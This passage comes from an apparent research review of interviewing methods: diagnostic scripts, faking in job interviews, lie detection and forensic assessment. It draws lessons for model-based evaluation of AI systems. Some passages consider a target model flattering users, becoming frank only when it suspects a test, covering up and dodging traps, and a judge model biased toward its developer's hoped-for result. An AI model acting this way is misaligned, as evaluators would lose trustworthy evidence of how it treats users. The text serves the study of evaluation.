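The advantage of structure disappears only if the range is very narrow. Sackett and colleagues calculate that indirect selection could narrow it that much only if the employer had chosen a very small share of applicants by a method that correlated at least 0.90 with the interview, which can't be common. Huffcutt and colleagues also corrected for indirect selection in the newer studies, and validity still rose with structure, from 0.20 at the least structured of four levels to 0.46, 0.71 and 0.70 at the others. Sackett and colleagues think these figures are too high because Huffcutt and colleagues assumed that employers hired only 5% of applicants, but the uncorrected correlations show the same pattern.

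Oh and colleagues have a second argument, which this objection doesn't affect. The results for structured interviews are lopsided in a way that suggests researchers left some disappointing ones unpublished. Adding 19 hypothetical missing studies lowers the uncorrected correlation from 0.266 to 0.202, barely above the 0.187 for unstructured interviews. But real differences between good and bad scripts could also make the results lopsided, and Oh and colleagues themselves treat the adjustment as a sensitivity test. Structure probably helps, but it is hard to say how much.

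Their analysis also suggests why structure helps. They cite a 2004 study by Frank Schmidt and Ryan Zimmerman, which found that averaging three or four unstructured interviews gives about the same validity as one structured interview. Oh and colleagues' figures imply reliabilities among employees of about 0.37 for one unstructured interview and 0.65 for one structured interview, and the formula for averaging raters gives 0.64 for three unstructured interviews. If this is right, a script mainly makes interviewers consistent, and an employer could get the same benefit by repeating the interview. Repeating interviews costs much less with models than with people.

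A script can also contain better questions than the interviewer would have thought of. Huffcutt, Roth and colleagues (2001) found in *Identification and Meta-analytic Assessment of Psychological Constructs Measured in Employment Interviews* that structured and unstructured interviews tend to measure different things, and that structured ones do better partly because they concentrate on qualities that matter more for the job. Identifying those qualities still takes skill, but the script's writer can do it once for every interviewer who uses the script.

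### Replacing the psychiatrist

The US National Institute of Mental Health planned to survey about 20,000 people in five places to find out how common mental disorders were. That was far more people than psychiatrists could interview, so Lee Robins, John Helzer and colleagues wrote the Diagnostic Interview Schedule (DIS), which they described in the *Archives of General Psychiatry* in 1981. Lay interviewers learned to use it in a week or two. They read each question word for word, and if someone reported a symptom, they used a flow chart to choose the follow-up questions. These established whether the symptom was serious enough to count, for example because the person had told a doctor about it, and whether drugs, alcohol or a physical illness always explained it. The interviewer wrote down a code, and a computer program later worked out the diagnoses.

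In the 1980s, the World Health Organization and American researchers developed the Composite International Diagnostic Interview (CIDI) from the DIS for use in many countries. It works in much the same way as the DIS.

Robins and colleagues first had a lay interviewer and a psychiatrist each give the DIS to the same 216 people, most of them psychiatric patients. The two interviewers' diagnoses agreed with an average kappa of 0.69. Both followed the same script, so this suggests that who reads it doesn't matter much. The comparison did not test whether the script leads to the diagnoses psychiatrists would make with their own questions.

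Two studies tested that in 1985, with less encouraging results. In Baltimore, James Anthony, Marshal Folstein and colleagues had psychiatrists examine 810 people from the survey with a different, more clinical interview. Kappas between the DIS and the psychiatrists' diagnoses ranged from −0.02 for panic disorder to 0.35 for alcohol disorders, with 0.25 for major depression. In St Louis, Helzer, Robins and colleagues had psychiatrists re-examine 370 people, and the two sets of diagnoses matched for 79% to 96% of people, depending on the disorder. Raw agreement is a lenient measure for rare conditions, but agreement still seems to have been better than in Baltimore. One likely reason is that the St Louis psychiatrists began with the DIS and then added their own questions, so the two interviews shared much of their content.

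The CIDI has had mixed results too. In Leicestershire, Traolach Brugha and colleagues (2001) compared it with a semi-structured clinical interview and found poor to fair agreement. Josep Maria Haro and colleagues (2006) compared a later version with clinicians' interviews in France, Italy, Spain and the United States. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, their measure is the average of the share of people with a disorder whom the script identifies and the share of people without one whom it clears. Guessing scores 0.5. The CIDI scored 0.76 for whether a person had ever had any of the surveyed disorders, and 0.62 to 0.93 for individual disorders.

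Fixed scripts seem to make errors in both directions. Levis and colleagues combined data from 57 studies in which 17,158 people had a depression interview and filled in a questionnaire about their symptoms, so people with similar scores could be compared. The comparison excluded one very brief scripted interview that diagnosed depression unusually often. Among people with few symptoms, the odds of a diagnosis of major depression were about three times as high in a fully structured interview as in a semi-structured one, though the confidence interval was wide (0.98 to 10.00). The odds were about equal for people with moderate symptoms, and half as high in the fully structured interview for people with severe ones.

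Random mistakes would produce this pattern. As an invented example, suppose that 2% of the mild group, 15% of the moderate group and 60% of the severe group have major depression, and that the script misses 30% of true cases and wrongly diagnoses 4% of everyone else. It would then diagnose 5%, 14% and 44% of the three groups. The odds of a diagnosis would be 2.8, 0.9 and 0.5 times the true odds, close to what Levis and colleagues found. The same script could give a fair estimate of how common depression is while being wrong about many individuals. Similarly, Haro and colleagues found that the CIDI's overall rates of disorders in the past year matched the clinicians' even though the two often disagreed about particular people. A scripted interviewer may therefore be more useful for comparing groups than for deciding about one person.

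### Do clinicians agree with one another?

The lay interviewers may not be entirely to blame for the low kappa of 0.25, because psychiatrists also disagree with one another. The field trials for DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, measured how much. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* describes how two clinicians at one of 11 academic centres interviewed each patient on separate occasions, using their usual methods and no script. Kappa was 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder but only 0.28 for major depression, and *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders* mentions that the depression figure has been criticised.

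In Baltimore, lay interviewers with a script agreed with psychiatrists about depression nearly as well as trained clinicians in the DSM-5 trials agreed with each other. The comparison is rough because the Baltimore study covered the general public, where depression is rarer and kappa tends to be lower, and its psychiatrists followed a standard examination, which probably made them more consistent than the DSM-5 clinicians. Still, disagreement between clinicians limits how closely any interviewer can match them. If two clinicians agree with a kappa of 0.28 and their errors are independent, even an interviewer who was always right would agree with either of them at only about √0.28, or 0.53.

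Researchers disagreed about whether 0.28 was acceptable. Helena Kraemer and colleagues, who helped design the trials, thought that 0.4 to 0.6 was a realistic goal for psychiatric diagnoses and that 0.2 to 0.4 would be acceptable. Two psychiatric researchers who had run the trial for the third edition objected in a letter, *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability*, that they had required 0.7 for good agreement, and that their old results would count as very good by the new standard.

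The older trials had often used an easier test, though. In most of them, according to Psychiatric News, two or more raters reviewed the same patient material at the same time. *Method Matters*, by Michael Chmielewski, Lee Anna Clark and colleagues (2015), compared this kind of test with one in which a second clinician interviews the patient again. Clinicians diagnosed 339 psychiatric patients with the semi-structured SCID. For 49 patients, a second clinician made a separate diagnosis from a recording of the interview. For 218, a second clinician held a new interview. The average agreement (kappa) was 0.80 with recordings and 0.47 with separate interviews.

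The clinicians who listened to recordings didn't have to conduct the interviews, and their judgments were similar. In some cases they had little chance to disagree, because the SCID lets an interviewer skip the remaining questions about a disorder once the main symptoms seem absent. If the first clinician skipped them by mistake, the second never heard the answers that would have revealed the error.

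Chmielewski and colleagues found little sign that patients had changed between interviews, which could also have lowered agreement. Patients' self-reported symptoms were very stable, and those whose reports changed were no more likely to get a different diagnosis. So most of the lost agreement probably arose in the interviews themselves, which suggests that drawing out the evidence causes more disagreement between trained clinicians than judging it does.

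Job interviews show a similar drop. McDaniel and colleagues report an average reliability of 0.81 when several raters sat in on one interview, and 0.52 when each interviewer saw the applicant separately. They attribute the difference to applicants answering inconsistently from one interview to the next. Some of the difference must be due to the interviewers, who will often have asked different questions.

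If inconsistent questioning is a large part of the problem, a script should help by keeping the questions the same. The evidence loosely fits this. In 2026, Weiyi Xie and colleagues combined 46 studies in which 8,146 people went through a standardised diagnostic interview twice. The average kappa was 0.69, according to HealthDay's *Diagnostic Interviews May Not Be Reliable for Behavioral Health Diagnoses* (2026), well above the DSM-5 figure for depression. The results varied enormously between studies, and Xie and colleagues could explain little of the variation. *Test-Retest Reliability of Standardized Diagnostic Interviews for Common Adult Psychiatric Disorders*, their paper, also reports that diagnoses of alcohol and drug disorders were more consistent than those of other mental disorders. Alcohol had the highest kappa in Baltimore as well. A question about how much somebody drinks is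 easier to script than one about whether their worrying is excessive.

Consistency has its limits, however, because two interviewers who read out the same misleading question will get the same misleading answer.

### When the answer doesn't fit the question

Michael Schober and Frederick Conrad's *Does Conversational Interviewing Reduce Survey Measurement Error?* (1997) measured how forbidding interviewers to explain their questions affects the accuracy of the answers. Professional interviewers telephoned people and asked standard questions from government surveys. The participants answered from documents about fictional people, so the researchers knew the right answers. One question was whether a person had bought any household furniture. Some participants had a receipt for a table, which clearly counts, but others had a receipt for a floor lamp, which the survey's official definition excludes.

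Half the interviewers had to read the question as written and let the participant interpret it. The others could explain the definition, even if nobody asked. In straightforward cases, nearly all answers were right in both groups. In cases like the lamp, 28% were right with the strict script and 87% with flexible interviewers. A participant who thinks a lamp is furniture says "yes" without hesitating, and the script gives the interviewer no reason to suspect a misunderstanding.

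Something similar seems to have happened with the DIS. When William Eaton and colleagues (2000) followed up the Baltimore sample, psychiatrists found many cases of depression that the DIS had missed, and agreement between the two was low (kappa = 0.20). Some of the people it missed had blamed their symptoms on a personal crisis or a physical illness. Someone who thinks "of course I couldn't sleep, my husband had just died" may not count the sleeplessness as a symptom, and so may answer "no" when asked about symptoms. A psychiatrist who hears about the husband can ask about the sleep again.

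A fixed script can also miss what an unexpected answer reveals. Suppose an interviewer asks someone whether they have ever been followed or spied on, and they reply, "Only after the trial." A clinician would ask about the trial. An interviewer whose script moves on to questions about doctors and medication would record a "yes" and might never learn that the person had testified against a gang. A script's author can prepare for common replies, but not for all of them. This matters more for questions about a person's reasons than for questions about drinking, because the replies are harder to predict.

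A script's scoring rule can also miss evidence in the answers it scores. Haro and colleagues predicted clinicians' diagnoses from people's individual CIDI answers instead of from the CIDI's own verdicts. The interquartile range of the scores for individual disorders rose from 0.71–0.86 to 0.87–0.96. Some of the gain may come from tuning the predictions to the same people. But the gain suggests that lay interviewers had drawn out more relevant evidence than the official rules used, and that a better judge could have used the rest without another interview.

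A psychiatrist can also see the same patient repeatedly as an illness develops, which neither a script nor a single clinical interview allows. The psychiatrist can return to an odd remark from the first meeting once later events have explained it. The editorial *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5* points out that the trials did not measure how much more reliable a diagnosis becomes with these repeated meetings.

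Schober and Conrad's flexible interviewers had studied the official definitions beforehand, and their interviews took more than three times as long, so their results don't necessarily support letting a weak interviewer depart from the script whenever an answer looks odd. An interviewer who doesn't know whether a lamp counts as furniture can't correct a participant who is wrong about it, and might talk one who is right into a mistake.

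## How do interviewees manage impressions, and which questions resist it?

The people who counted a floor lamp as furniture were trying to answer correctly. A job applicant also wants to be hired, so she chooses what to say partly for its effect on the interviewer. Psychologists call this impression management, and much of it is honest. For example, an applicant can talk about her best project instead of her dullest one without misleading anyone. Levashina and Campion (2007), in *Measuring Faking in the Employment Interview*, use "faking" only for deceptive impression management, in which people consciously distort their answers to get a better score or make a better impression.

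An interviewee can fake an answer without saying anything false. Suppose a man left his last job because he saw no chance of promotion, had fallen out with his supervisor and was exhausted. If he mentions only the lack of promotion prospects and leaves out the rest on purpose, Levashina and Campion would call his answer faking, even though it is true.

### Four kinds of faking

Levashina and Campion collected 125 ways of faking from earlier research, advice books for job seekers and interviews with 35 candidates. They turned these into a questionnaire that distinguishes four kinds of faking. Two of them, exaggeration and invention, are deceptive forms of self-promotion. The others are covering up and ingratiation, which means winning the interviewer over with insincere praise or feigned agreement. The table shows how 85 undergraduates answered within a day of a real job interview, on a scale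 from 1 (to no extent) to 5 (to a very great extent).

| Kind | Example | Did it at all | Average extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingratiation | Pretending to share the interviewer's views | 95% | 2.6 |
| Exaggeration | Overstating one's responsibilities in an earlier job | 95% | 2.2 |
| Covering up | Not mentioning problems in past jobs, even when asked | 86% | 1.9 |
| Invention | Claiming skills one doesn't have | 80% | 1.6 |

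The percentages are high partly because they include anyone who admitted to a single item "to a little extent". The average score for invention is between "no extent" and "a little". Still, 34% of the students said they had passed off someone else's experience or accomplishment as their own, which is hard to excuse as a slip. They answered anonymously, but some may have been too embarrassed to admit everything. *Thou Shalt not Lie!* cites another study in which 81% of interviewees told at least one lie in a 15-minute interview.

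### How much it helps

At the end of the semester, the same 85 students reported whether the interview had led to another interview or a job offer. In Levashina and Campion's statistical model, a typical first-round candidate who neither invented nor covered up anything had a 31% chance of success. Inventing "to a little extent" raised the chance to 77%, and covering up to a little extent lowered it to 11%.

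These estimates are very imprecise. Each extra point on the invention scale multiplied the odds of success by about 8, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to more than 30. The effect of covering up was not statistically significant, and covering up had almost no correlation with success (0.01) before the statistical model adjusted for the other kinds of faking. The 2014 review by Levashina and colleagues describes a later study of mock interviews in which invention was associated with lower ratings.

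Larger samples give more stable estimates, though they mostly mix honest and deceptive tactics. A review that combined studies of structured interviews found that self-promotion correlated 0.26 with interview ratings, nonverbal tactics such as smiling and eye contact 0.18, ingratiation and similar tactics 0.13, and defensive tactics such as apologies 0.12. Of two applicants, the one who self-promotes more will get the better rating about 58% of the time. Some of that advantage may be deserved, because good applicants have more to promote. Researchers have since tried to separate honest tactics from deceptive ones. *I (might be) just that good*, for example, presents a questionnaire that measures only honest impression management.

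Structuring an interview seems to weaken the effect of impression management somewhat. The review cites a 2009 meta-analysis by Murray Barrick and colleagues, in which the correlation between verbal impression management and ratings was 0.27 in loosely structured interviews and 0.17 in highly structured ones.

It may also matter who gives the rating. Peck and Levashina (2017), in *Impression Management and Interview and Job Performance Ratings*, estimated the correlation between impression management and interview ratings at 0.27 when the interviewer rated the applicant and 0.11 when an observer did, after correcting for unreliable measurement. The 0.11 was not statistically significant. These results favour the paper's prediction that an interviewer who is busy asking questions might have less attention left for separating substance from charm, over its rival prediction that an interviewer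 might listen more actively than an observer and so filter the charm out better. But the observer studies covered only 943 people, and the applicants in them used fewer tactics. This is mild support for having a separate judge score a model's transcript.

Impression management correlates more strongly with interview ratings than with job performance, which suggests that it doesn't merely reflect competence. Peck and Levashina report that Barrick and colleagues found a correlation of 0.47 with interview ratings but only 0.15 with ratings of job performance. Peck and Levashina's own estimate for job performance is higher, at 0.24, but it concerns how employees present themselves to their supervisors at work, so it doesn't show that impression management in an interview predicts job performance.

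### Past behaviour or a hypothetical case?

Structured interviews mostly ask about past behaviour or hypothetical situations, two of the question types that George compared. Levashina and Campion wrote ten pairs of matching questions, one of each type. In the pair on persuasion, the past-behaviour question asked for a time when the applicant had a good idea, met opposition and tried to win people round. The situational question asked the applicant to suppose they had a great idea that their colleagues opposed, and to say how they would persuade them.

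The situational question is easier to fake. Anyone who knows what a good colleague would do can say that they would listen to the objections, find common ground and suggest a small trial. They don't need to have ever done this, and nobody can show that they wouldn't. To fake an answer about something they did, an applicant has to invent an idea, some opponents and an outcome, keep the details consistent, and risk the interviewer knowing someone who could contradict the story.

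Levashina and Campion tested this with 151 students, who had practice interviews for a course and then reported anonymously how much they had faked. Those who answered past-behaviour questions faked somewhat less overall than those who answered hypothetical ones (1.62 against 1.83 on the five-point scale). They did less of the milder kinds of faking, exaggeration and ingratiation, but the differences in the more serious kinds, invention (1.36 against 1.41) and covering up, were not statistically significant. One reason may be that an applicant who has never faced opposition to a good idea can answer the hypothetical question honestly, but has to disappoint the interviewer or make up a story when asked for an example.

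The 2014 review pooled four studies and found that past-behaviour questions drew about half a standard deviation more self-promotion than situational ones. This needn't conflict with the experiment, because people asked about an achievement may promote themselves simply by describing it truthfully.

Past-behaviour questions also predict job performance slightly better than situational questions. Two meta-analyses in the review both found an uncorrected correlation with performance of 0.31 for past-behaviour questions, compared with 0.25 and 0.26 for situational ones. The two types seem to measure different things, so resistance to faking may not explain the gap. Situational questions tend to reflect job knowledge or general mental ability, while past-behaviour questions tend to reflect experience and perhaps some personality traits. This counts against situational questions as a test of character,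 because a capable target may be able to describe what an honest or patient person would do whether or not it would do the same.

A dilemma might make the right answer less obvious. The psychologists who developed situational questions around 1980 asked sawmill workers whether they would go to work or look after ill relatives. Many later interviewers dropped the dilemmas, and according to the 2014 review, nobody had tested whether dilemmas reduce faking.

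Past-behaviour questions don't transfer easily to models. A language model typically has no memory of its earlier conversations, so when asked about a time it stood up to a user, it can only decline to answer or make something up. An automated interviewer can instead stage such a situation, as the small model did with the blood-pressure readings. The target then has to act rather than describe its behaviour, though this works only if it believes the situation is real.

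### Why follow-up questions can backfire

For half of the 151 students, the interviewer also followed each answer with at least one neutral question from a fixed list, such as "Why?" or "Could you please elaborate?" Faking averaged 1.91 with follow-ups and 1.52 without, nearly twice the difference that question type made, and all four kinds of faking increased. Levashina and Campion had expected follow-ups to discourage faking, because a liar would have more to make up. Past-behaviour questions without follow-ups produced the least faking (1.41), and situational questions with follow-ups the most (1.98).

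The students said afterwards that they had taken the follow-ups as hints about which answers mattered. Purdue University's news release on the study describes candidates who then exaggerate, embellish or conceal to suit the interviewer. An interviewer model that keeps returning to one subject could give the model it is assessing the same kind of hint.

Follow-ups may also have increased reported faking simply by making answers longer. The questionnaire covered the whole interview, so a student who talked for twice as long and was truthful just as often might still report more faking. The students also knew that the study was about ways of impressing interviewers, which may have given them the idea. The experiment measured only how much people faked, not how easily others could detect it. A longer lie gives a judge more to compare and check, so follow-ups could increase faking and still make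 it easier to detect.

Other follow-up questions might do better. The 2014 review proposes asking who can confirm an accomplishment, how many people were on the team, or what the applicant would do if the plan failed. It hypothesizes that the first two make a false answer riskier and the third makes a rehearsed one less useful. Written questionnaires offer some support, since people exaggerate less on them when they have to give details. Such questions take little expertise to ask, so even a small model could use them. But asking who can confirm an answer adds no real risk unless the interviewer or the judge has something to check the answer against.

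### Do interviewers notice?

People are generally poor at detecting lies, and job interviewers seem to be no exception. *Honest and Deceptive Impression Management in the Employment Interview* (Roulin, Bangerter and Levashina, 2015) reports five experiments in which 246 professional interviewers and 270 novices watched videos and marked impression management as it happened. Participants often missed it, and they were worse at spotting deceptive tactics than honest ones. Their performance varied with the type of question but not with their experience.

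Experience may not help interviewers notice faking because they get so little feedback. An applicant who lied well and got the job is unlikely to mention it later, and the interviewer never sees most rejected applicants again. If professionals are no better than novices at noticing faking, a weak interviewer is at little disadvantage in this respect. However, the experiments compared people with more and less practice, and a gap in ability between the interviewer and the applicant might matter more.

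In the experiments, interviewers' evaluations of applicants were still related to how much impression management they thought they saw. An interviewer who marks down suspected fakers may penalise honest applicants and miss the real fakers. An earlier paper on real interviews, *Interviewers' perceptions of impression management in employment interviews* (Roulin, Bangerter and Levashina, 2014), warns that interviewers may wrongly believe they can see through applicants. A judge model that lowers a score because an answer sounds too polished could make the same mistake.

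Faking is also hard to prevent. *Thou Shalt not Lie!* reports three experiments with different countermeasures, none of which reduced faking or people's intention to fake. Warnings also annoyed some applicants.

### Do abler applicants fake better?

The best evidence on a target's own ability comes from written questions rather than interviews. *They Don't Do It Often, But They Do It Well* (Levashina, Morgeson and Campion, 2009) studied 17,368 applicants for entry-level professional jobs in the US government. They answered 88 multiple-choice questions about their background, such as how often they had settled disagreements in a team, and took tests of verbal ability and job-related knowledge.

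Three of the biographical questions asked about things that don't exist: a government form, the "Wentzel Technique" for solving budget problems, and "Johnson's Dyadic Approach" to avoiding conflict in teams. Levashina and colleagues treated anyone who claimed to have used one of these as a faker, and 24% of the applicants did. These false claims did not count towards the biographical score. All the scores in the table have an average of about 100 and a standard deviation of 10 across all applicants.

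| False claims | Share of applicants | Verbal ability | Job knowledge | Biographical score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 101.1 | 100.9 | 98.9 |
| One | 16% | 97.6 | 97.8 | 102.3 |
| Two | 7% | 94.8 | 95.7 | 105.3 |
| Three | 1% | 83.6 | 89.4 | 108.2 |

Applicants who made more false claims had less ability but better biographical scores, presumably because they exaggerated elsewhere too. Ability also correlated more strongly with the biographical score among applicants who made more false claims. For job knowledge, the correlation was 0.17 among applicants who made no false claims, and 0.24, 0.31 and 0.40 among those who made one, two and three. For verbal ability, it rose from 0.20 to 0.30, 0.37 and 0.39. Levashina and colleagues conclude that people with more ability fake less often but gain more when they do.

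*A Model of Faking Likelihood in the Employment Interview* (Levashina and Campion, 2006) treats faking as a product of capacity, willingness and opportunity. Able applicants have more capacity to fake, but may be less willing because they expect to do well honestly or suspect a trap. When experimenters instruct everyone to fake, willingness no longer varies, and abler people tend to distort their answers more successfully.

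The second finding is weaker than the correlations make it look, because a correlation also depends on how widely people vary. Verbal ability varied far more among the fakers, with a standard deviation of 19.8 among those who made three false claims and 8.8 among those who made none. A wider spread in ability can raise the correlation even if each extra point of ability is worth no more than before. What an extra point is worth is

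gain per point = r × (spread of biographical scores) / (spread of ability)

where r is the correlation. On this measure, ten extra points of verbal ability went with 2.2 more biographical points among applicants who made no false claims, and with 2.5, 2.7 and 2.1 among those who made one, two and three. That is hardly a trend. For job knowledge, the gain rose more clearly, from 1.8 to 2.2, 2.7 and 3.0. Levashina and colleagues' own regressions agree, since the interaction with faking was statistically significant for job knowledge but not for verbal ability. So the advantage of able fakers may be real, but it seems modest and depends on the test.

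The first finding has a different weakness. A question about an imaginary technique catches only people careless enough to claim they have used it. An able applicant might exaggerate how often they settle disagreements, which nobody can check, without claiming to have used the Wentzel Technique. There is a hint of this in the results. Only 2% claimed to have used the form, which would have been the easiest claim to check, and their verbal ability was especially low at 88.9, compared with an average of 96.6 for the 21% who claimed to have used Johnson's approach. Some of the people who made no false claims were probably faking too, but more carefully, so the study doesn't show whether able people fake less or are just better at avoiding detection.

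These two explanations have different consequences for a weaker interviewer. If stronger targets fake less, they are easier to assess. If they fake as much but avoid the obvious traps, a clean result means less as targets get stronger. To use such traps, the interviewer also has to devise one the target won't recognise, which is harder when the target knows more.

Interviews might increase the advantage that ability gives applicants who fake, because they have only seconds to work out what the interviewer wants, find an answer and keep it consistent with their earlier ones. *Individual Difference Variables and the Occurrence and Effectiveness of Faking Behavior* (2017) tested this with a survey of 222 people and simulated interviews with another 108. It found no evidence that mental ability made faking more effective, or that social skill did so in the simulated interviews.

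That isn't strong evidence against an effect. If the 108 interviewees split evenly into fakers and non-fakers, the difference between the two groups' correlations would have a standard error of about 0.2. Among the government applicants, the correlation with job knowledge differed by only 0.07 between those who made no false claims and those who made one. A study of 108 people would almost certainly miss a difference that small. The interviewees' abilities also fell within the human range, and a model that reasons at length before each reply is under much less time pressure than a nervous applicant.

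The 2014 review cites research by Cornelius König and colleagues in which applicants who were better at working out what an interview measured got better ratings. This doesn't require deceit, because an honest applicant who knows that a question is about leadership can choose a more relevant example. But the rating then partly measures how well the applicant works out what the interviewer is looking for, which is probably where a stronger model has its greatest advantage.

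### When impression management is itself evidence

Some impression management reveals something true about the applicant. The 2014 review gives the example of restaurant servers and casino staff, who must seem competent and likeable to strangers within minutes, so charming an interviewer is close to a sample of their work. An interviewer hiring an engineer would do better to ignore charm, because it isn't a sample of the job. Ingold, Kleinmann and colleagues describe a continuing debate about whether self-presentation harms the prediction of job performance, and the answer probably depends partly on the job.

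Impression management is more likely to do harm when the aim is to assess character. The review describes a 2005 experiment by Chad Van Iddekinge and colleagues, in which students took a structured interview designed to measure personality. Among those told to answer honestly, interviewers' ratings correlated with the students' own ratings at 0.43 for altruism and 0.32 for self-discipline. Among those told to behave like job applicants, none of the correlations was statistically significant. The interviewers weren't necessarily to blame, because these students may have slanted their own ratings as well as their interview answers.

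Whether impression management hinders the assessment of a model depends on whom the model is trying to impress. If it takes the interviewer for an ordinary user and praises a bad plan, the praise is itself the sycophancy that the interview was meant to detect, so the interviewer doesn't need to see through it. If the model suspects that the user is a tester and becomes unusually frank, its frankness is weak evidence of how it treats users. Covering up is harder to learn from than flattery, because the interviewer must first find out what is missing.

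## How do forensic interviewers get at what a person hides?

Forensic interviewers question suspects, offenders and defendants, many of whom have a strong reason to hide something. People are bad at detecting lies from how someone talks and behaves. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 reports of experiments in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying, without training or equipment. They were right about 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies, because they tended to believe what they heard.

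Being more suspicious doesn't make people better at telling lies from truths. In experiments where people caught more lies, they usually also mistook more truths for lies (r = −0.53), so the experiments differed more in how suspicious people were than in how well they could tell the two apart.

Most of the experiments used equal numbers of lies and truths. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) examines the consequences of this artificial mix. The mix matters a great deal when lies are rare. If 10 statements in 100 are lies, judges who perform as Bond and DePaulo's did will flag about 5 of the lies and 35 of the 90 truths, so only about one accusation in eight will be right.

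People who read transcripts did about as well as people who heard the speaker, and better than people who watched silent video. So a judge model that has only a transcript is probably not at much of a disadvantage.

### Why demeanour is a poor guide

*Cues to deception* (2003), a meta-analysis of 158 possible signs of lying, found that liars are somewhat less forthcoming and more tense, but that many behaviours have little or no connection with lying. Hartwig's doctoral thesis, *Interrogating to detect deception and truth* (2005), explains that liars may feel afraid or guilty, have to keep an invented story straight, and may seem stiff because they are trying to control their behaviour. But innocent suspects also fear being disbelieved, a well-rehearsed lie can take no more effort than the truth, and people who habitually manipulate others may not feel uncomfortable about lying.

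Judges could also be looking for the wrong signs. In 51 of 58 countries in one survey, the sign of lying that people mentioned most often was a shifty gaze, which is not a valid sign. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, tested whether weak signs or wrong beliefs do more harm. They used the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed to separate the quality of the available cues from the way people use them:

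accuracy = (how well cues predict the truth) × (how well cues predict verdicts) × (how closely the two predictions match)

Each term is a correlation. The second term is high when judges respond to the same cues the same way each time, and the third is high when they give the cues roughly the right weights. The table compares lie detection with averages from 249 studies of other judgements. The averages in the last column don't multiply exactly.

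| | Lies | Other judgements |
|---|---|---|
| How well cues predict the truth | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| How well cues predict verdicts | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Match between the predictions | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy | 0.21 | 0.56 |

People seem to weight the cues quite well (0.93), even though they can't say which ones they use. Eye contact, for example, had little to do with their verdicts (r = −0.15). Hartwig and Bond inferred the 0.93 from the other three figures and estimate that it could be as low as 0.73 under different assumptions. The main limit is how weakly the cues predict lies (0.36). Even a judge who used them perfectly would raise accuracy only from 0.21 to 0.36. If lies were as predictable as the things people judge in other studies (0.80), the same judges would reach 0.80 × 0.63 × 0.93, or 0.47.

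The 0.36 covers only the cues that researchers thought to measure, and a very able judge might notice others. Still, practice doesn't seem to help much, since people who assess credibility for a living do no better than anyone else. Training has also had little effect, and in one experiment a course in bogus cues and a course in real ones both helped slightly. Hartwig and Bond recommend making liars and truth-tellers behave more differently, which is the interviewer's job.

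### Comparing the person with the file

The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), developed by the Canadian psychologist Robert Hare, relies on facts from outside the interview. The assessor usually begins with the person's file, which may include criminal, school, employment and psychiatric records. A semi-structured interview then covers the person's work, relationships and offences. The assessor scores 20 items from 0 to 2, for a maximum of 40. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the usual danger zone starts at 30.

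Suppose a prisoner says he left his last three jobs for better ones, but the file shows that all three employers dismissed him, two of them for theft. The work history in the file affects his score for irresponsibility, and his false account is evidence for the checklist's item on pathological lying. An assessor who finds the prisoner delightful should also consider whether to give him points for superficial charm, and the file helps the assessor judge whether he is manipulative or merely pleasant.

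A file contains only what somebody recorded, so an offender who was never caught may have a clean one. Records can also be wrong, or can repeat one official's opinion for twenty years.

The method needs independent facts, and a weak interviewer can use many of them. It takes little skill to see that a man can't have worked in Leeds in a year he spent in prison. Judging whether he is glib takes more skill, and even experts disagree about such things. Palo Alto University's *What Should Forensic Psychologists Know About PCL-R Training for Field Reliability Challenges* describes a study of trials over whether offenders were sexually violent predators, where experts for each side had scored the same offenders. The reliability of their total scores was 0.39, so differences between the offenders accounted for well under half of the variation in scores. When the experts disagreed, their scores consistently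 favoured the side that had hired them.

### Which side is paying?

Lawyers might hire experts who already lean their way. To rule this out, Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues ran an experiment, published in 2013 as *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same case files, and misled some into thinking they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. The researchers attracted experienced practitioners by offering them free training, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*. Only four participants saw through the deception, according to RSOL Wisconsin's *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools* (2013).

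Experts who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher risk scores. The effect was stronger on the PCL-R than on the Static-99R, a scale for sexual offenders that relies mostly on recorded facts such as age and previous convictions. RSOL Wisconsin reports that the difference on the Static-99R was statistically significant for only one of the four cases.

Not every expert was biased, and Murrie describes those who were as "less objective than they thought". Pacific Standard reports that public employees suspected private practitioners of bias, and that older and younger experts suspected each other.

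Nobody in this experiment interviewed an offender, so the bias arose entirely in judging. An interviewer with the same loyalties might add to it by asking questions that suit one side. The experts were well qualified, so there is no reason to think that capability alone would make a judge model immune. A judge that knows what result the developer hopes for could lean towards that result, whether the judge is stronger or weaker than the target.

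Factual items leave less room for this, and a weak judge can score them, but they reveal less about character. The quality of the evidence may also matter. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* discusses later research that links the bias to flawed evidence. If that link holds more widely, the danger is greatest with an ambiguous transcript, which a weak interviewer is likely to produce.

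### Symptoms that patients rarely have

A defendant may pretend to be mentally ill to avoid a trial or a prison sentence. The Structured Interview of Reported Symptoms (SIRS), which Richard Rogers and colleagues published in 1992, relies on such a person's limited knowledge of mental illness. Most people know that some patients hear voices, but not which symptoms are rare or seldom occur together.

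The examiner reads out fixed questions. Some are about symptoms that real patients rarely report, some are about absurd symptoms, and others are about pairs of symptoms that are each fairly common but seldom occur together. The real questions are confidential, but an invented example is "Do the voices stop when you take off your shoes?" A patient will almost always say no, while a faker who thinks a mad person should say yes to everything may say yes. One odd answer proves little, since a genuine patient may be confused or misunderstand the question, so the examiner totals the answers to each kind of question and compares the totals with those of genuine patients and known fakers.

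The current edition has 172 items, 32 of which repeat earlier questions to detect inconsistent answers. Its publisher, PAR, reports that it identifies 80% of people who are faking and clears 97.5% of those who aren't. In PAR's calculations, 31.8% of people are faking. Where fakers are rarer, more of those the test accuses will be genuine patients, even if its error rates stay the same:

| Share of people faking | Share of "faking" verdicts that are correct |
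|---|---|
| 31.8% | 94% |
| 10% | 78% |
| 1% | 24% |

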